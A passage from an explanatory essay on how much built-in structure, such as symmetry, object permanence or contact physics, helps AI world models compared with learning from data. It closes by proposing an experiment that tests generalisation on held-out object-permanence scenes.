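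The value of built-in assumptions depends on how expensive data is to collect. In the Science and Technology Daily article, Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese company Shengshu Technology, describes the data for world models as a pyramid. The base is internet video, which is abundant and from which models can learn basic facts, such as that objects do not vanish. The narrow top is recordings of robots handling things, from which models can learn whether a particular grip will slip, but these are expensive to collect. If Zhu is right, built-in assumptions about object permanence, much disputed in psychology, may be among the less useful ones for engineers, and built-in knowledge of contact and friction may be more useful.

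An exact symmetry is the safest assumption to build in because it cannot fail in a new situation. Brehmer and colleagues found that models with built-in symmetry had an advantage at every compute budget they tested, and the work on atomic forces suggests that this advantage can grow with scale. Assumptions that are only usually true are riskier, as AXIOM's trouble with recoloured objects shows. The less certain an assumption is, the stronger the case for making it a default that data can correct.

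Designers most hope that built-in structure will help in unfamiliar situations, but the evidence is thinnest there. Treger and Ullman's result with new actors supports the hope, though in a world made to fit the label. Vafa's network failed when the task changed, which shows a weakness of learning from prediction alone, but does not show that a network with some built-in physics would have succeeded. Researchers could use the object permanence clips to test whether structure helps. They could train two models, one with object slots and one without, on scenes from 120 of the 150 programs, then test both on the other 30.
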